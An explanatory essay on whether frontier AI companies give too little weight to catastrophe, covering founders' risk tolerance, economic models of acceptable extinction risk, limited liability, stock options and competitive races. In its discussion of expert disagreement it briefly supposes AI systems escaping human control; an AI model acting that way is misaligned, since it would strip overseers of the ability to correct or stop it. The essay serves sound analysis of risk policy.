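# Do AI companies give too little weight to catastrophe? Founders' risk tolerance, incentives and the record of other hazardous industries

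## The question and what would count as underweighting a catastrophe

Frontier AI companies train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Leaders of several of these companies say publicly that the technology could cause a catastrophe, up to human extinction, and they continue to build it. In 2023 the chief executives of the three main AI companies signed a statement that called the risk of extinction from AI a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war (*Taking control*, 2023). *The Economics of p(doom)* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) reports that the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI have mentioned odds of disaster of about 10% to 25% in interviews, though they were talking about different outcomes, some short of extinction.

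These numbers reached a mass audience in September 2026, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and, in a post that drew more than 110 million views, accused the leading laboratories of gambling with people's lives. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* argued that almost nobody would accept a one-in-ten chance of disaster from a plane, a drug or a nuclear reactor. The article also acknowledged that inside a laboratory "10%" can be shorthand for enormous uncertainty about something without precedent.

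An AI company underweights a possible catastrophe when it gives the catastrophe less influence on a decision than its probability and total harm, including harm to outsiders, would justify. A catastrophe here is a loss so large that the company could not pay for it. Building a dangerous technology is not necessarily underweighting, since the benefits might be larger than the harm. A company that publicly gives high odds of catastrophe may still be underweighting it if those odds don't change what the company does.

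### The companies

Three of the leading developers grew with venture capital. OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit laboratory and started taking venture money in 2019. Former OpenAI employees founded Anthropic in 2021 and also turned to venture investors. Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023; it now belongs to his rocket company SpaceX and operates as SpaceXAI, the name used in SiliconANGLE's *SpaceXAI releases flagship Grok 4.6 model with advanced reasoning capabilities* (2026). Google, Meta and Microsoft are established firms that can pay for AI out of older businesses such as advertising and software. The distinction between the two groups isn't sharp, since Google's main laboratory, DeepMind, was a startup until Google bought it in 2014, and Meta's founder still controls the company.

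Anthropic and OpenAI have been too large to call startups for some time. In November 2026, Anthropic raised $81.3 billion at a valuation of $1.5 trillion in the largest stock-market debut on record, according to The Business Times' *Anthropic valued at US$1.5 trillion as IPO raises record US$81 billion* (2026). Google was among the main investors lined up for the sale, as Dina reported in *Anthropic’s IPO seeks up to $64.4B at a $1.4 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI, which is still private, raised $11 billion the same month at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI gets $11 billion funding at $1.25 trillion valuation, source says* (2026), up from $852 billion in March. The venture firms Sequoia Capital, Founders Fund and Andreessen Horowitz joined that round, which followed a postponed stock-market listing, according to the Chinese financial site 金融界 in *消息称OpenAI完成110亿美元首期新融资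 估值1.25万亿美元* (2026).

Anthropic still has other traits of a startup. *What to know before Anthropic goes public* (ABC News, 2026) reports that its seven founders still work there, that each held 3.6% to 3.7% of the voting common shares before the listing, and that the company lost $80.7 billion on revenue of $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026. So a theory about founders' temperament can still apply to Anthropic, and also to Meta. A theory about firms with nothing to lose fits a trillion-dollar company much less well for moderate accidents, but it becomes relevant again for large ones. If each death is valued at $10 million, a company worth $1.5 trillion could cover 150,000 deaths, and its value would fall once it had caused them.

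### Expected value, risk tolerance, loss aversion and externality

Expected value is the sum of the possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A ticket with a 1% chance of paying $500 has an expected value of $5. Likewise, a 1% chance of losing $10,000 has an expected cost of $100.

Risk tolerance is the willingness to accept a wider spread of outcomes in exchange for a higher average. Suppose two people who each own $1,000 are offered a coin toss that wins $100 or loses $90, an average gain of $5. Economists describe a person's attitude to such a bet with a risk aversion coefficient, often written gamma, which measures how fast extra consumption loses value to that person. If the first person has a gamma of 1, taking the toss is as good as owning $1,000.50 for certain, so they play. If the second has a gamma of 2, it is only as good as owning $996, so they decline. Both know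 the odds, and neither has made a mistake. Growiec and Prettner use values from 0.7 to 2 in their calculations, a range they consider wide enough to hold the reasonable estimates.

Loss aversion means weighing a loss more heavily than a gain of the same size. Somebody with $100,000 in the bank could easily afford to lose $100, so even with a gamma of 2 they would accept a coin toss that wins $110 or loses $100. But if they felt each lost dollar as strongly as two gained ones, they would turn it down.

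An externality is a cost that falls on people who took no part in the decision. Suppose a coin toss wins the player $10 on heads and costs a neighbour $30 on tails. On average, each toss gains the player $5 but loses the two of them $10 together. Even a perfectly informed and quite cautious player would keep tossing, because the neighbour bears all the losses.

### Three failures that look alike from outside

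Suppose a company expects $60 million in profit from releasing a model, and the release carries a 1% chance of an accident that does $10 billion of harm. Leaving aside any benefit to customers, the expected harm of $100 million exceeds the profit, so a decision-maker who counted everyone's gains and losses would hold the model back. The company could still release it, for reasons quite different from one another.

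**The estimate is too low.** If the company believes the chance is 0.1%, it calculates an expected harm of $10 million, and release looks right even with every victim counted. The remedy is better information from outside testing, reports of accidents and near misses, and forecasts by people with no stake in the answer. But nobody has a record of AI catastrophes to check an estimate against. The economists Growiec and Prettner calculate the probability from four guesses: that AI able to replace all human labour arrives, that it takes over the main decisions, that its goals conflict with human welfare from the start, and that goals which began well later go wrong and cannot be corrected. Setting all four at one half gives a 19% chance of doom. Lowering the last two to one tenth reduces it to about 5%. They present these numbers as illustrations, and it would be hard to prove a company wrong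 if it picked the lower set.

**The estimate is sound, but the decision-maker tolerates too much risk.** Suppose instead that the profit is $120 million and that the company belongs to the people who would suffer the accident, whose entire wealth is $10 billion. The average outcome is now a gain of $20 million, or 0.2% of that wealth. Most owners would still refuse to risk everything they have for that. A chief executive who accepts on their behalf has judged the odds correctly but is too tolerant of risk for the job. More forecasting would not help. The remedy is to change who decides, or to bind the decision-maker to a limit agreed beforehand.

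Such limits are rare in AI. According to the *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), an organisation's risk tolerance, the level of risk it is willing to accept, is often only implicit in company policies and practices. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded the documents in which companies set out how they will handle severe risks, and found none that stated tolerance as probability multiplied by severity. xAI came closest to giving a number, with a threshold for misuse of more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage, but this defines only how severe an outcome must be to count, not how high a probability of it the company will accept.

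**A company can estimate the risk correctly and still release the model, because others would bear most of the loss.** Suppose the company in the example with the $60 million profit owns $1 billion in all. Limited liability, the rule that owners can lose no more than they invested, caps its loss there. Its own expected cost is $10 million against $60 million of profit, so it releases the model, even though this leaves the world $40 million worse off on average. The remedy has to change the payoffs or take the choice away, through liability, regulation or compulsory insurance. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) argues for compulsory insurance on the grounds that insurers would insist on minimum safety measures. Insurance might also correct low estimates, because an insurer sets its price from its own estimate of the risk.

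Only underestimating the risk and tolerating too much of it are errors of judgment or temperament. The distinction matters in practice because persuading executives that AI is dangerous does nothing about an externality, and a liability law does little to deter someone who expects no accident.

The failures are harder to tell apart than to define. Behavioural economists separate estimate from tolerance by giving every subject the same odds, so that differences in their choices must come from their attitudes to risk. *Some Large Language Models Exhibit Consistent Risk Attitudes* (2026) applies the same idea to chatbots. This method does not work for a chief executive deciding about real AI, because there are no agreed odds. An executive who presses ahead may think the danger is small, or may think it is large and accept it.

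Extinction fits poorly with the usual idea of an externality, in which a third party bears all the harm. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models the race to build human-level AI as one in which a disaster strikes every competitor as well. Bankruptcy law can't protect a founder from that. Still, a founder who considers only personal losses counts one life, or one family, out of some eight billion people, and so leaves out nearly all of the harm. The usual analysis applies in full to a disaster that kills thousands but leaves the company's leaders unharmed.

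### The case that the companies weigh the risk correctly

One reply is that the danger is small. Bengio and colleagues report that experts disagree about whether AI could escape human control with extreme results. Some find extinction plausible, while others think that AI systems will never develop the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Estimates of the risk collected by Growiec and Prettner range from under 0.01% to over 95%. Someone whose estimate is near the bottom of that range could build AI at full speed without giving too little weight to catastrophe.

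The benefits may also be worth a real risk. If we count only people now alive, a 1% chance of extinction means an expected loss of 80 million lives. About 60 million people die every year, so if AI medicine prevented a third of those deaths, it would save 80 million lives in four years. This calculation leaves out future generations, whose loss would count heavily against taking the risk. It also assumes that the medicine depends on taking the risk, though a slower and safer route might provide it too. Growiec and Prettner themselves argue against the gamble. At the levels of risk aversion they find realistic, a planner acting for humanity would pay a great deal to remove even a small risk of extinction, and might forgo the technology if the risk remained.

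The companies' most distinctive defence is that others would build AI even if they abstained. An airline passenger who distrusts a plane can stay on the ground, but a company that stops building AI leaves its competitors at work, so its own contribution to the danger may be small or even negative. Suppose the remaining developers would bring a 20% chance of disaster, and a careful entrant, with an even chance of getting there first, would bring 10%. Entry then lowers the total risk to 15%. But if the extra competitor makes everyone hurry, and this adds five percentage points to each figure, the total returns to 20%. Bengio and colleagues give some reason to worry about this, since a firm that delays a release for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious rivals. Anthropic's legal form is meant to allow for such losses. It is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders'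 interests against the responsible development of AI for humanity's long-term benefit, as Axios noted in *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026). How much protection that gives under pressure depends on how the company behaves.

### Three proposed causes

If AI companies do underweight catastrophe, one explanation may be the kind of people who found them. Founders may tolerate more risk than other people, or rate their own prospects too highly. AI founders may also be a more select group, because people who think the technology is too dangerous to build don't usually start companies to build it. Growiec and Prettner expect that a few political leaders or heads of AI companies will take the gamble on everyone's behalf, and write that these people's public appearances and careers suggest exceptionally low aversion to existential risk. This is the two economists' impression, as they did not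 test anyone's risk aversion. Fear of AI can also lead people to found AI companies. OpenAI and Anthropic both had founders who said they went into AI because they feared what others would do with it.

Incentives could produce the same behaviour in people of any temperament. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* argues that managers probably put short-term revenue growth ahead of long-term safety, and that many AI firms are startups using up their cash quickly. The point about cash was stronger before Anthropic's listing. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms, and finds that the supplier may spend too little on safety because it does not receive the full value of its safety work. The firms that buy the model generally spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's profit. Tsoy considers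 harms such as toxic output and misinformation, so the result applies to catastrophe only by analogy.

The last possible cause of underweighting is expected-value reasoning about small probabilities. Someone who considers only the average outcome will accept a small chance of losing everything each time the prize is big enough. Staking all one's money on a 51% chance of doubling it is a winning bet on average, yet after ten rounds only about one player in 840 has any money left. With AI, the imagined prize can be arbitrarily large and the probability of ruin is a guess, so any error in that guess directly affects the result. The method does not inherently favour recklessness, because it can also justify extreme caution if the potential harm is treated as unlimited.

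Each explanation predicts a different failure and answers to different evidence.

| Proposed cause | Failure it would mainly produce | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| Founder selection | Low estimates; too much tolerance | Surveys and tests that compare founders with managers and the public; AI leaders' own statements |
| Incentives | Costs left to outsiders | Economic models; statistical studies of firms in hazardous industries; experiments with competitive races; AI companies' ownership and conduct |
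| Expected-value reasoning | Too much tolerance | Formal models of how much risk is worth taking; experiments on rare disasters; the reasons AI leaders give for going ahead |

Accident investigations are relevant to more than one category in the table. They can show what managers knew before a disaster and what they stood to gain by ignoring it, which is often the only way to tell whether they underestimated the risk or had bad incentives.

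## Expected-value models of how much catastrophic risk is worth taking

Several economists and philosophers have tried to calculate how large a chance of human extinction would be worth accepting for the benefits AI might bring. Their answers range from almost zero to more than 90%, mostly because their models make different assumptions about the value of extra wealth and extra years of life.

### Jones's model

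Much of the later work builds on *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023) by Charles Jones, a Stanford economist who studies growth. The final version appeared in a journal as *The AI Dilemma* (2024). In the model, a society can switch on a powerful AI and must decide how many years, T, to let it run. While it runs, consumption per person grows at a rate g, and there is a probability δ (delta) each year that everyone dies. After T years, consumption has grown from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and the chance that humanity is still alive has fallen to e^(−δT). If humanity survives, consumption per person stays at the higher level for ever.

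One more year of AI raises consumption by a fraction g but puts the whole value of life at risk. Jones measures the value of a year of life as v(c) = u(c)/(u′(c)c), where u(c) is the utility, or wellbeing, a person gets from consuming c, and u′(c) is the extra utility from one more unit of consumption. Dividing by u′(c) converts utility into money, and dividing by c expresses it as a multiple of a year's consumption. If δ is the probability of catastrophe in that year, the expected loss is δ × v(c) and the gain is g, so continuing is worthwhile until v(c) reaches g/δ. Population size and the discount rate multiply the loss and the gain equally, so they drop out.

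American policymakers value a life at about $10 million. For a 40-year-old with 40 years to live, that is $250,000 a year, roughly six times the $40,000 that an average American consumes. The value of a year of life relative to a year's consumption, v, is therefore about 6 today. Jones assumes that AI raises growth to 10% a year, from the usual 2%. If the yearly risk of extinction is 1%, the ratio of growth to risk, g/δ, is 10, and the AI should run until people are so rich that a year of life is worth ten times what they consume in a year.

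How long that takes depends on gamma, the risk aversion coefficient. With a gamma of 1, which economists call log utility, v is 6 + ln(c), where c is consumption as a multiple of today's level. For v to reach 10, consumption has to rise by a factor of e⁴, or about 55. At 10% growth this takes 40 years, and the chance of extinction during that time is 1 − e^(−0.4), or 33%. With a gamma of 2, v is 7c − 1, which reaches 10 when consumption is only 57% higher than today.

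| Gamma | Best choice at a yearly risk of 1% | Rise in consumption | Total chance of extinction | Best choice at a yearly risk of 2% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Run for 40 years | 55-fold | 33% | Stop at once |
| 2 | Run for 4.5 years | 57% | 4% | Stop at once |
| 3 | Run for 2.4 years | 27% | 2% | Stop at once |

At a yearly risk of 2%, g/δ is 5, which is already below today's 6, so the AI should never run, whatever the value of gamma. With log utility, raising the yearly risk from 1% to 2% therefore changes the best choice from accepting a one-in-three chance that everyone dies to never running the AI. Jones describes both risk figures as "completely made up", and nobody knows how to measure a difference of one percentage point.

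### Bounded utility and longer lives

When gamma is above 1, utility has a ceiling. With a gamma of 2, utility in Jones's model is 7 − 1/c, which is 6 today and stays below 7 however rich people become. Even unlimited wealth would therefore raise the value of being alive by at most a sixth, while extinction would eliminate it. Log utility has no ceiling, so a large enough gain in wealth can outweigh any risk of death below 100%.

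Jones built a second version, in which AI brings a one-time risk of extinction and the alternative is ordinary growth of 2% a year. The table gives the highest risk worth taking.

| Gamma | AI raises growth to 10% | AI brings infinite consumption at once | AI raises growth to 10% and halves the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

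The 7.1% follows from the ceiling. A jump from 6 to 7 would justify a one-in-seven risk, but ordinary growth would eventually deliver part of the same gain. At the discount rate Jones uses, that halves the justifiable risk. With a gamma of exactly 1, infinite consumption would justify any risk below 100%, which Jones finds unappealing.

The ceiling doesn't limit the value of longer lives. In the last column, AI cuts the death rate from 1% to 0.5% a year, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. An extra year of life is no less valuable because a person is already rich, and dying of cancer is as final for that person as dying in an AI catastrophe. Jones discounts the future by 1% a year on top of the death rate, so a steady stream of wellbeing is worth 50 times its yearly amount at today's death rate (1/0.02) and about 67 times at the lower one (1/0.015). A 25% chance of losing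 the larger stream makes the two equal, which accounts for most of the increase in acceptable risk.

If the 10% to 25% risks that heads of AI companies have mentioned were risks of extinction, a person with a gamma of 2 or 3 shouldn't accept them for greater wealth, but might for a doubled lifespan. Stated odds alone therefore don't prove that an executive gives catastrophe too little weight. Jones acknowledges that the model leaves out both safety research and the option of waiting for it. Houlden (2024) added pauses to the model in *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’*. After a correction to the code in August 2025, a pause is the best choice under some settings.

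### Entrepreneurs, the rich and the poor

In slides for a July 2025 talk, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones added beneath the 33% result, "Maybe entrepreneurs are not very risk averse?" Jones had made the point at more length in 2024 in *At what point do we decide AI's risks outweigh its promise?*, an article from SIEPR, a Stanford economics institute. If the people designing AI tolerate far more risk than the average person, they may take gambles that the average person would refuse. This is a conjecture, and Jones did not measure founders' attitudes to risk, though other researchers have.

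The model also gives successful founders a reason for caution, because they are rich. With a gamma of 2, a year of life for someone who consumes 100 times the American average is worth 699 years of their consumption. That person should refuse a yearly extinction risk above 0.014% in return for 10% growth, while the average American's limit is 1.67%. With a gamma of 1, the rich person's limit is 0.94%, so wealth makes much less difference. The rich should be bolder than everyone else only if gamma is below about 0.83. Growiec and Prettner considered a gamma of 0.7 to 2 reasonable, a range that includes all of these cases. A billionaire who believes the risk is serious and presses ahead for personal gain must have a gamma near 1 or lower, or want something that money does not already buy, such as a much longer life or a place in history.

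People on low incomes have more to gain from growth, so Jones expects them to be more willing to take the risk. If rich countries choose caution on behalf of humanity, they could be denying poor countries a gamble those countries would take. The model gives everyone the same consumption, so it doesn't show whether the poor would receive the gains.

### Repeated double-or-nothing bets

Sam Bankman-Fried, founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, defended a more extreme position than log utility. In *Sam Bankman-Fried on Arbitrage and Altruism*, a March 2022 episode of the podcast Conversations with Tyler, the economist Tyler Cowen asked whether a utilitarian should be risk-neutral about social welfare, caring only about its expected total. Bankman-Fried said yes, and that he felt very strongly about it. Cowen then described a game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth and a 49% chance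 of everything disappearing, and asked whether Bankman-Fried would keep playing it, double or nothing.

Bankman-Fried accepted the hypothetical only with two caveats. He wanted to assume that the two Earths would not interact, since people might have colonised the second one anyway, and he wondered how anyone could know that these were the real odds. When Cowen objected that repeated play would end in nonexistence, he replied that it might end in "an enormously valuable existence".

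Each round multiplies the expected number of Earths by 1.02. After ten rounds the expected value is 1.22 times the stake, but the chance of having anything left is 0.51¹⁰, or 0.12%. All of the expected value comes from that outcome, in which the player has 1,024 Earths. A risk-neutral player would still have no reason to stop, because the eleventh round again adds 2% to the expected value. A player who never stops is certain to lose everything.

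If Cowen's game were played for money, a gambler with a gamma of 1 would bet only 2% of their wealth each time. But the social planner in Jones's model would accept the original game even with bounded utility, because a second Earth doubles the number of people and leaves what each one consumes unchanged. The planner adds up everyone's wellbeing, and the bet raises the expected number of equally happy people by 2%. To refuse it, a planner would have to value a second Earth less than the first, or consider extinction worse than the sum of the deaths.

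FTX went bankrupt in November 2022, and a jury convicted Bankman-Fried a year later of defrauding its customers. 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that had presented him as a positive example on its podcast, withdrew its endorsement within days of the bankruptcy. Bankman-Fried professed risk neutrality and lost other people's money without their agreement, but the collapse doesn't show that risk-neutral reasoning caused the loss. His answer about imaginary Earths is weak evidence of how he made decisions at the exchange, and a calculation that counted the customers' losses might well have favoured leaving their deposits alone. FTX is also a single case that became famous because it ended badly, and founders with the same philosophy whose bets paid off would be much harder to find.

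### When to launch

Longer lives have their greatest effect in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026) by Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who did much to draw attention to extinction risk from AI. He counts only the interests of people now alive. He compares building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since 170,000 people die every day without it. The average person has about 40 years left. If AI medicine kept everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. Launching at once would then lengthen the average life whenever (1 − x) × 1,400 exceeds 40, where x is the chance that AI kills everyone, so any risk below 97% would qualify. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

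The 97% figure comes from comparing launching now with never launching. If people can instead wait while safety research reduces the risk, Bostrom finds that the best time to launch is when the risk has fallen to (m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r), where m₀ and m₁ are the yearly death rates before and after a successful launch and r is the rate at which the risk declines. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes a tenth of what remains each year, the best wait is about nine years, and the risk at launch is 19%. If safety work halves the risk every year, the best wait is about four years, and the risk at launch is 3%. Bostrom suggests moving quickly towards the capability and then being ready to pause for months or a few years before full use, when researchers can study the actual system.

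Bostrom grants that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once. He allows for this with a gamma of 0.26, applied to years of life instead of consumption. This weak correction lowers the 97% limit only to about 93%, and it would still make a 40% chance of immediate death acceptable in exchange for a doubled lifespan. In *Full speed ahead!*, the Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström doubts that people think this way. He expects that most people, if asked what risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the chance to live to 1,000, would find the question absurd and would not agree to even 1%.

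*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* does not claim to settle policy. In the online discussion of the paper, Bostrom described its focus on existing people as one component of a fuller ethical view, not the position he would endorse overall.

### Future generations

Leaving out people who are not yet born can change the answer enormously. Häggström (2025) calculates in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people means 8,000 expected deaths. If the calculation instead uses Bostrom's earlier estimate that 10¹⁶ people might live on Earth in future, the same chance means ten billion expected lives lost. In Jones's model, the acceptable risk falls towards zero as the discount rate does, even when the potential gain is infinite consumption.

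The effect reverses if AI also lengthens lives, because future people would live longer too. With very little discounting and a halved death rate, the highest acceptable risk in Jones's model rises above 90%, even with a gamma of 3. This is partly because the model holds the birth rate constant, so fewer deaths make the population grow faster for ever. In a simpler example with a fixed number of births and a doubled lifespan, the highest acceptable risk is 50%.

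A founder who ignores future generations will take more risk than humanity should, even if that founder badly wants to survive. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (Binder, 2021) found that a risk of a few percent could easily be a rational gamble for humanity, and that selfish actors should accept still more. A reply in the discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* defends leaving future generations out because voters and governments usually give little weight to people who might live thousands of years from now, but that common practice doesn't make it right. Häggström cares about future generations but considers it unnecessary to bring them into this argument, because the possible death of everyone now alive is reason enough for caution.

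### Probabilities that nobody can measure

These limits are useful only to someone who has an estimate of the risk. *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (Weitzman, 2009) examined what happens to expected values when past experience cannot rule out extreme losses. The probability of ever larger losses may then decline only slowly, which statisticians call a fat tail. Suppose that each doubling of the harm cuts its probability to a quarter. Each step then adds half as much to the expected harm as the one before, and the total is finite. If each doubling only halves the probability, every step adds the same amount and the total grows without limit. Weitzman concluded that this kind of uncertainty can matter more to climate policy than the discount rate, the usual subject of dispute. In response, Nordhaus (2010), another climate economist, stressed that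 the most extreme result, in which the expected value does not exist, requires strong risk aversion as well as a fat tail.

Weitzman's result does not carry over directly to Jones's model. Jones sets the utility of being dead at zero, so each person's loss from extinction is large but finite, and for a one-time gamble only the average of the possible risks matters. Fat tails matter again if the size of the loss is also uncertain, for instance because it includes all future generations. Even without fat tails, uncertainty about the risk does not justify using a low estimate. Someone who gives a 10% chance to the pessimists' estimate of 95%, and a 90% chance to a risk of 0.01%, should act on an average of about 9.5%. That is above every limit in Jones's model for a gamma of 2 or 3, unless AI also lengthens lives.

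Häggström puts the present risk well into double-digit percentages and accepts that others may dispute this. He argues that developers should have to show before release that the risk is small. Otherwise, a company could treat the lack of a reliable estimate as permission to proceed.

No one has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the danger, either. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models a regulator who wants to cap the monthly risk of losing control of AI without delaying development by more than a year. The model assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, a figure from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, which makes proposals for slowing frontier AI. In the model, the risk falls to 8% if the company first devotes all its computing power to safety, then resumes development while still giving safety whatever computing power it can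 spare. Customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. This works only if safety research reduces the risk fast enough. If it doesn't, the regulator has to give up either the cap or the deadline.

### How much to spend on prevention

A society that goes ahead with AI can still pay to make it safer. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) starts with the United States' response to Covid-19, in which the country gave up about 4% of GDP to deal with a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. If a life is valued at $10 million, removing a 1% risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, which is more than a year's GDP per person.

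The right amount to spend depends on how much spending can reduce the risk. In Jones's central case, AI poses a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending a full year's GDP would remove half of that removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year, which leaves a risk of 0.67%. Across ten million simulations that Jones ran with varied assumptions, the best share averaged 8.1% of GDP. It was at least 1% of GDP in about 65% of the runs and zero in 33%, where the risk was very small or spending did little to reduce it.

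None of these figures includes any value for future generations, so the case for prevention doesn't depend on counting them. For the United States, 1% of GDP is about $290 billion a year. Jones calculates this sum for the whole country and doesn't hold any single company to it, which would be unfair. He argues that AI laboratories impose huge externalities, and asks whether a tax on AI chips should pay for safety research.

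*The Paradox of Doom* (Growiec and Prettner, 2025) describes a force that could hold such spending down. People value the future less when they may not live to see it. Parents can partly make up for dying because their children will enjoy what they leave behind, but extinction would leave no one to inherit. In the paper's model, a family that cares equally about all its generations, in a stable population, discounts the future at a yearly rate equal to the yearly risk of extinction. A benefit 50 years away keeps 95% of its value if that risk is 0.1%, and 36% if it is 2%. People who come to believe that extinction is likely may therefore invest less in the future, including in projects that would prevent extinction.

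The two economists allow one large exception, which covers any prevention policy that people believe would lower the risk. In Jones's calculation, doubling the initial risk from 1% to 2% raises the best level of spending from 15.8% to 23.2% of GDP. The paradox is therefore most convincing where people think nothing will work. Neither economist tested whether fear of extinction makes real people or companies less patient.

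### Risk imposed without consent

Even a favourable calculation does not settle who may take the gamble. Häggström imagines a taxi driver who wants to jump an opening drawbridge to save five minutes, with a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. The driver at least asks the passengers. Shortly before OpenAI released its GPT-5 model, Häggström observed that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked few or none of the eight billion people whose lives might be at stake.

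Häggström acknowledges that the medical rule of informed consent doesn't solve the problem. Giving every person a veto would stop almost all large projects, including many that have made people richer, but without a veto some people bear a risk they have refused. Häggström instead asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In his reply to Bostrom, he suggests a solid majority of the world's population as a reasonable minimum and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

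Bostrom's surgery analogy suggests an answer: people who are dying now have not consented to delay. Neither launching nor waiting can have everyone's agreement. But that is a reason to find a fair way to decide, not a reason to give special authority to a company that profits from one of the choices.

A personal limit is also easy to misapply. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk that someone would accept from AI their "Faust parameter". He set his own at 2%, partly because AI might protect humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying the limit separately to each new model. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases, even though each release stayed within the limit.

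## Economic models of liability, equity pay and competition

A company can take a gamble that is bad for the world even if its executives know the odds and are no bolder than anyone else. Economists explain this by looking at who gains and who bears the losses. Some models describe a single company that can't lose more than it owns. Others describe a race, in which a company or country that holds back may lose to a rival.

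### Limited liability

Suppose a company with assets of $100 billion can release an AI model that will earn it $50 billion if all goes well. If the release goes wrong, it does $5 trillion of harm, but the company loses only its $100 billion in assets. With a 2% chance of disaster, the company gains $47 billion on average, while society, counting both the profit and the harm, loses $51 billion. The company breaks even at a 33% chance of disaster and society at about 1%. At any risk between those figures, the company can expect to profit from a release that leaves society worse off on average.

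This leaves out whatever the model is worth to customers beyond the price they pay. If that value exceeded about $52 billion, the release would be worthwhile for society too, even at a 2% risk. Limited liability gives a company a reason to ignore most of the harm, but some of the releases it chooses will still benefit society.

Jensen and Meckling (1976), in *Theory of the Firm*, analysed how the interests of a company's managers, shareholders and lenders conflict. A company deep in debt may prefer a risky project to a safe one, because the shareholders keep the gains while the lenders bear much of the loss. Lenders can anticipate this, so they charge more interest or write limits into the loan. The people an AI disaster would harm have no contract with the company, so they can do neither.

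In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, the legal economist Shavell (1986) analyzed accident risks when a firm is judgment-proof, meaning it has too few assets to pay for the harm it might cause. For someone who owns $30,000, a court judgment of $100,000 is no worse than one of $30,000. Shavell's other example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets, considering a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may build the plant when it shouldn't, and may then spend too little on safety.

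The AI company in the example has the same reason to neglect safety. Suppose $1.5 billion of safety work would cut the risk from 2% to 1%, sparing the world $50 billion of expected harm. If the law makes the company pay for any harm it causes, up to the $100 billion it has, the work reduces its own expected loss only from $2 billion to $1 billion, so the company will not fund it.

Shavell found that this problem is milder under a negligence rule, which makes a company pay only if it failed to take proper care. Spending the $1.5 billion would then remove the whole $2 billion of expected liability, so the company would spend it. But a court would have to decide what proper care means for a technology with few settled safety standards. The rule also gives a careful company no reason to consider the harm that remains. With the risk at 1%, the release would still cost society an average of $2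 billion more than it brings in, but the company would owe nothing and go ahead.

A judgment-proof company also has little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 bought $100,000 of cover, seven-tenths of the premium would insure against damages they couldn't have paid anyway. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) examines laws that require firms to hold a minimum level of assets or buy insurance. A minimum asset requirement can keep poorer firms out of activities that are worth doing, and a requirement of $5 trillion would keep out almost every company in the world. Compulsory insurance tends to make firms safer if the insurer can observe how careful they are, but otherwise it may make them less careful, because the insurer pays for the harm they cause.

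*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* adds that the prospect of a government bailout can cap a company's losses, even if the company has ample assets. The article recommends a specialised insurer for the few largest AI developers, ideally one they own jointly, that would cover only catastrophic risks. Its author works for an AI insurance company.

### Stock options

Pay can make the gamble even more attractive. A stock option is the right to buy a share at a price fixed in advance. If the share price rises above that level, the holder can buy at the fixed price and keep the difference, and otherwise can let the option lapse. Limited liability gives ordinary shares a similar payoff, since the owners keep all the gains but lose nothing further once the company is worthless.

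Suppose one executive of the $100 billion company owns 1% of its shares, and another holds options to buy 1% at today's price. Success earns each $500 million. Disaster costs the shareholder $1 billion, so the shareholder would accept at most a 33% risk of disaster, the same limit as the company. The option holder loses only options that would bring no profit if exercised today. Leaving aside what those options might have earned later without the release, the option holder stands to gain from any release with some chance of success.

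Options lose this effect once the company has grown. If the second executive's options were issued when the company was worth $10 billion, they are already worth $900 million, and the executive has nearly as much to lose as the shareholder. The highest risk worth taking falls to 36%. Early employees of a successful startup therefore have much the same incentives as its owners, and the incentive to gamble is strongest for people with newly issued options.

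### Future profits, reputation and the founders' own lives

A successful company has more to lose than its present assets, because a disaster would also end its future profits. If investors value the company at $500 billion, its owners break even on the same gamble at a 9% risk. At $1.5 trillion, Anthropic's valuation when it listed, they break even at 3%, much closer to the 1% at which society breaks even. Victims could not collect all of that value, because much of it is future profit that a ruined company would never earn, but the fear of losing it can still make the owners careful.

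These figures assume the prize stays at $50 billion. If the prize grows in proportion to the company, the limit stays at 33%. A company that will run out of money unless its next release succeeds has no future profits to protect.

Reputation, like future profits, gives a company a reason to avoid accidents, because customers may leave after even a small one. But an accident can damage companies that had nothing to do with it. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* discusses an AI equivalent of Three Mile Island, the 1979 accident at an American nuclear plant, as a collective problem for the industry. Each developer has too little reason to prevent such an accident, because its competitors would bear part of the damage.

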